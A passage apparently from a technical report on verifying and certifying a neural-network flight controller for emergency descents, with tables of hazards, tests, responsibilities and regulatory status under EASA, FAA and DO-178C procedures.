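| The emergency begins in untested conditions | The envelope covers all planned cruise altitudes and speeds | Tests across the envelope, flight plans | No planned cruise outside the tested envelope |
| Sensors or actuators are inaccurate | Descents succeed with all permitted errors present together | Tests at the limits, measurements of the hardware | No failure at the limits, and measured errors stay inside them |
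| Commands arrive late | The total delay stays below the longest that descents tolerate | Delay tests, worst-case execution time, bench tests | The calculated delay is below the tolerated delay |
| The installed network differs from the trained one | Both command the same angles | Whole descents with both versions | Identical commands, or all tests repeated with the installed version |

The acceptance rule for the load uses the peak in each descent, which avoids the problem with the delivery vehicle's mean. The 3,000 descents must include sensor errors, actuator errors and delays at realistic frequencies. Otherwise they would bound the failure rate only for a vehicle with perfect hardware.

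Random descents will rarely combine several errors at their limits, so the programme tests those combinations separately. If engineers set the angle error, altitude error, lift, drag and air density each to its highest or lowest permitted value, there are 32 combinations. With 50 starting conditions for each, the test needs 1,600 descents, or about 16 hours in real time. The angle error should stay constant throughout each descent so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

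The worst combination may still lie between the limits. Adaptive stress testing can look for it, but there is no simple pass mark, because a persistent adversarial search will probably find some failure. The team should replay each failure, estimate how often its conditions occur and decide whether the controller needs retraining. EASA's September paper suggests that AI-based tools may not need their own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A replayed failure would meet that condition. If the team cites the absence of failures as evidence, it relies on the search itself, so the tool would probably need qualification.

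The next table shows who is responsible for each step and whether the step is an established requirement or a proposal. "Required" means that the step is already mandatory for conventional systems under the FAA's procedures, or under DO-178C if the applicant uses it.

| Activity | Owner | Repeat after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and safety assessment | Vehicle safety engineers | New use, new hardware or an unforeseen failure | Required, but the choice of STPA is a proposal |
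| Test plan hidden from developers | Independent verification team | Every failed submission | Proposed in AMLAS-RL |
| Proof about the network | Verification team | Any change to the weights | Proposed |
| Random descents | Verification team | New weights, hardware, simulator or cruise conditions | Tests against requirements are required, the statistical rule is proposed |
| Tests at the limits and failure search | Verification team | New weights, hardware or simulator | Proposed |
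| Worst-case execution time | Software engineers | New code, processor, compiler or network structure | Required |
| Comparison of trained and installed networks | Software engineers | New weights, code, processor or compiler | Proposed |
| Bench tests with real hardware | Integration engineers | New weights, code or hardware | Tests of the installed software are required, added delays are proposed |
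| Flight tests | Applicant and authority | Changes that affect the approved design | Required |
| Monitoring of errors and cruise conditions | Operator | Continuous | Proposed for this controller |

The order matters because some failures make later work pointless. The timing analysis should come before training ends, in case the network is too slow. The proof and the tests at the limits come next, because they can reject a bad controller quickly. Only a controller that passes them should go on to the random descents, the hardware bench and flight trials. Full-speed emergency descents would be too dangerous as a first trial, so the early flights should check the simulator's values for lift, drag, sensor errors and actuator speed under gentler conditions.

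A controller that passed every test in the programme would still not meet DO-178C's traceability objectives at Level A. The applicant would have to agree with the authority on another means of compliance, preferably before training begins. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions about new uses of AI, so that neither side discovers such a problem late in certification.
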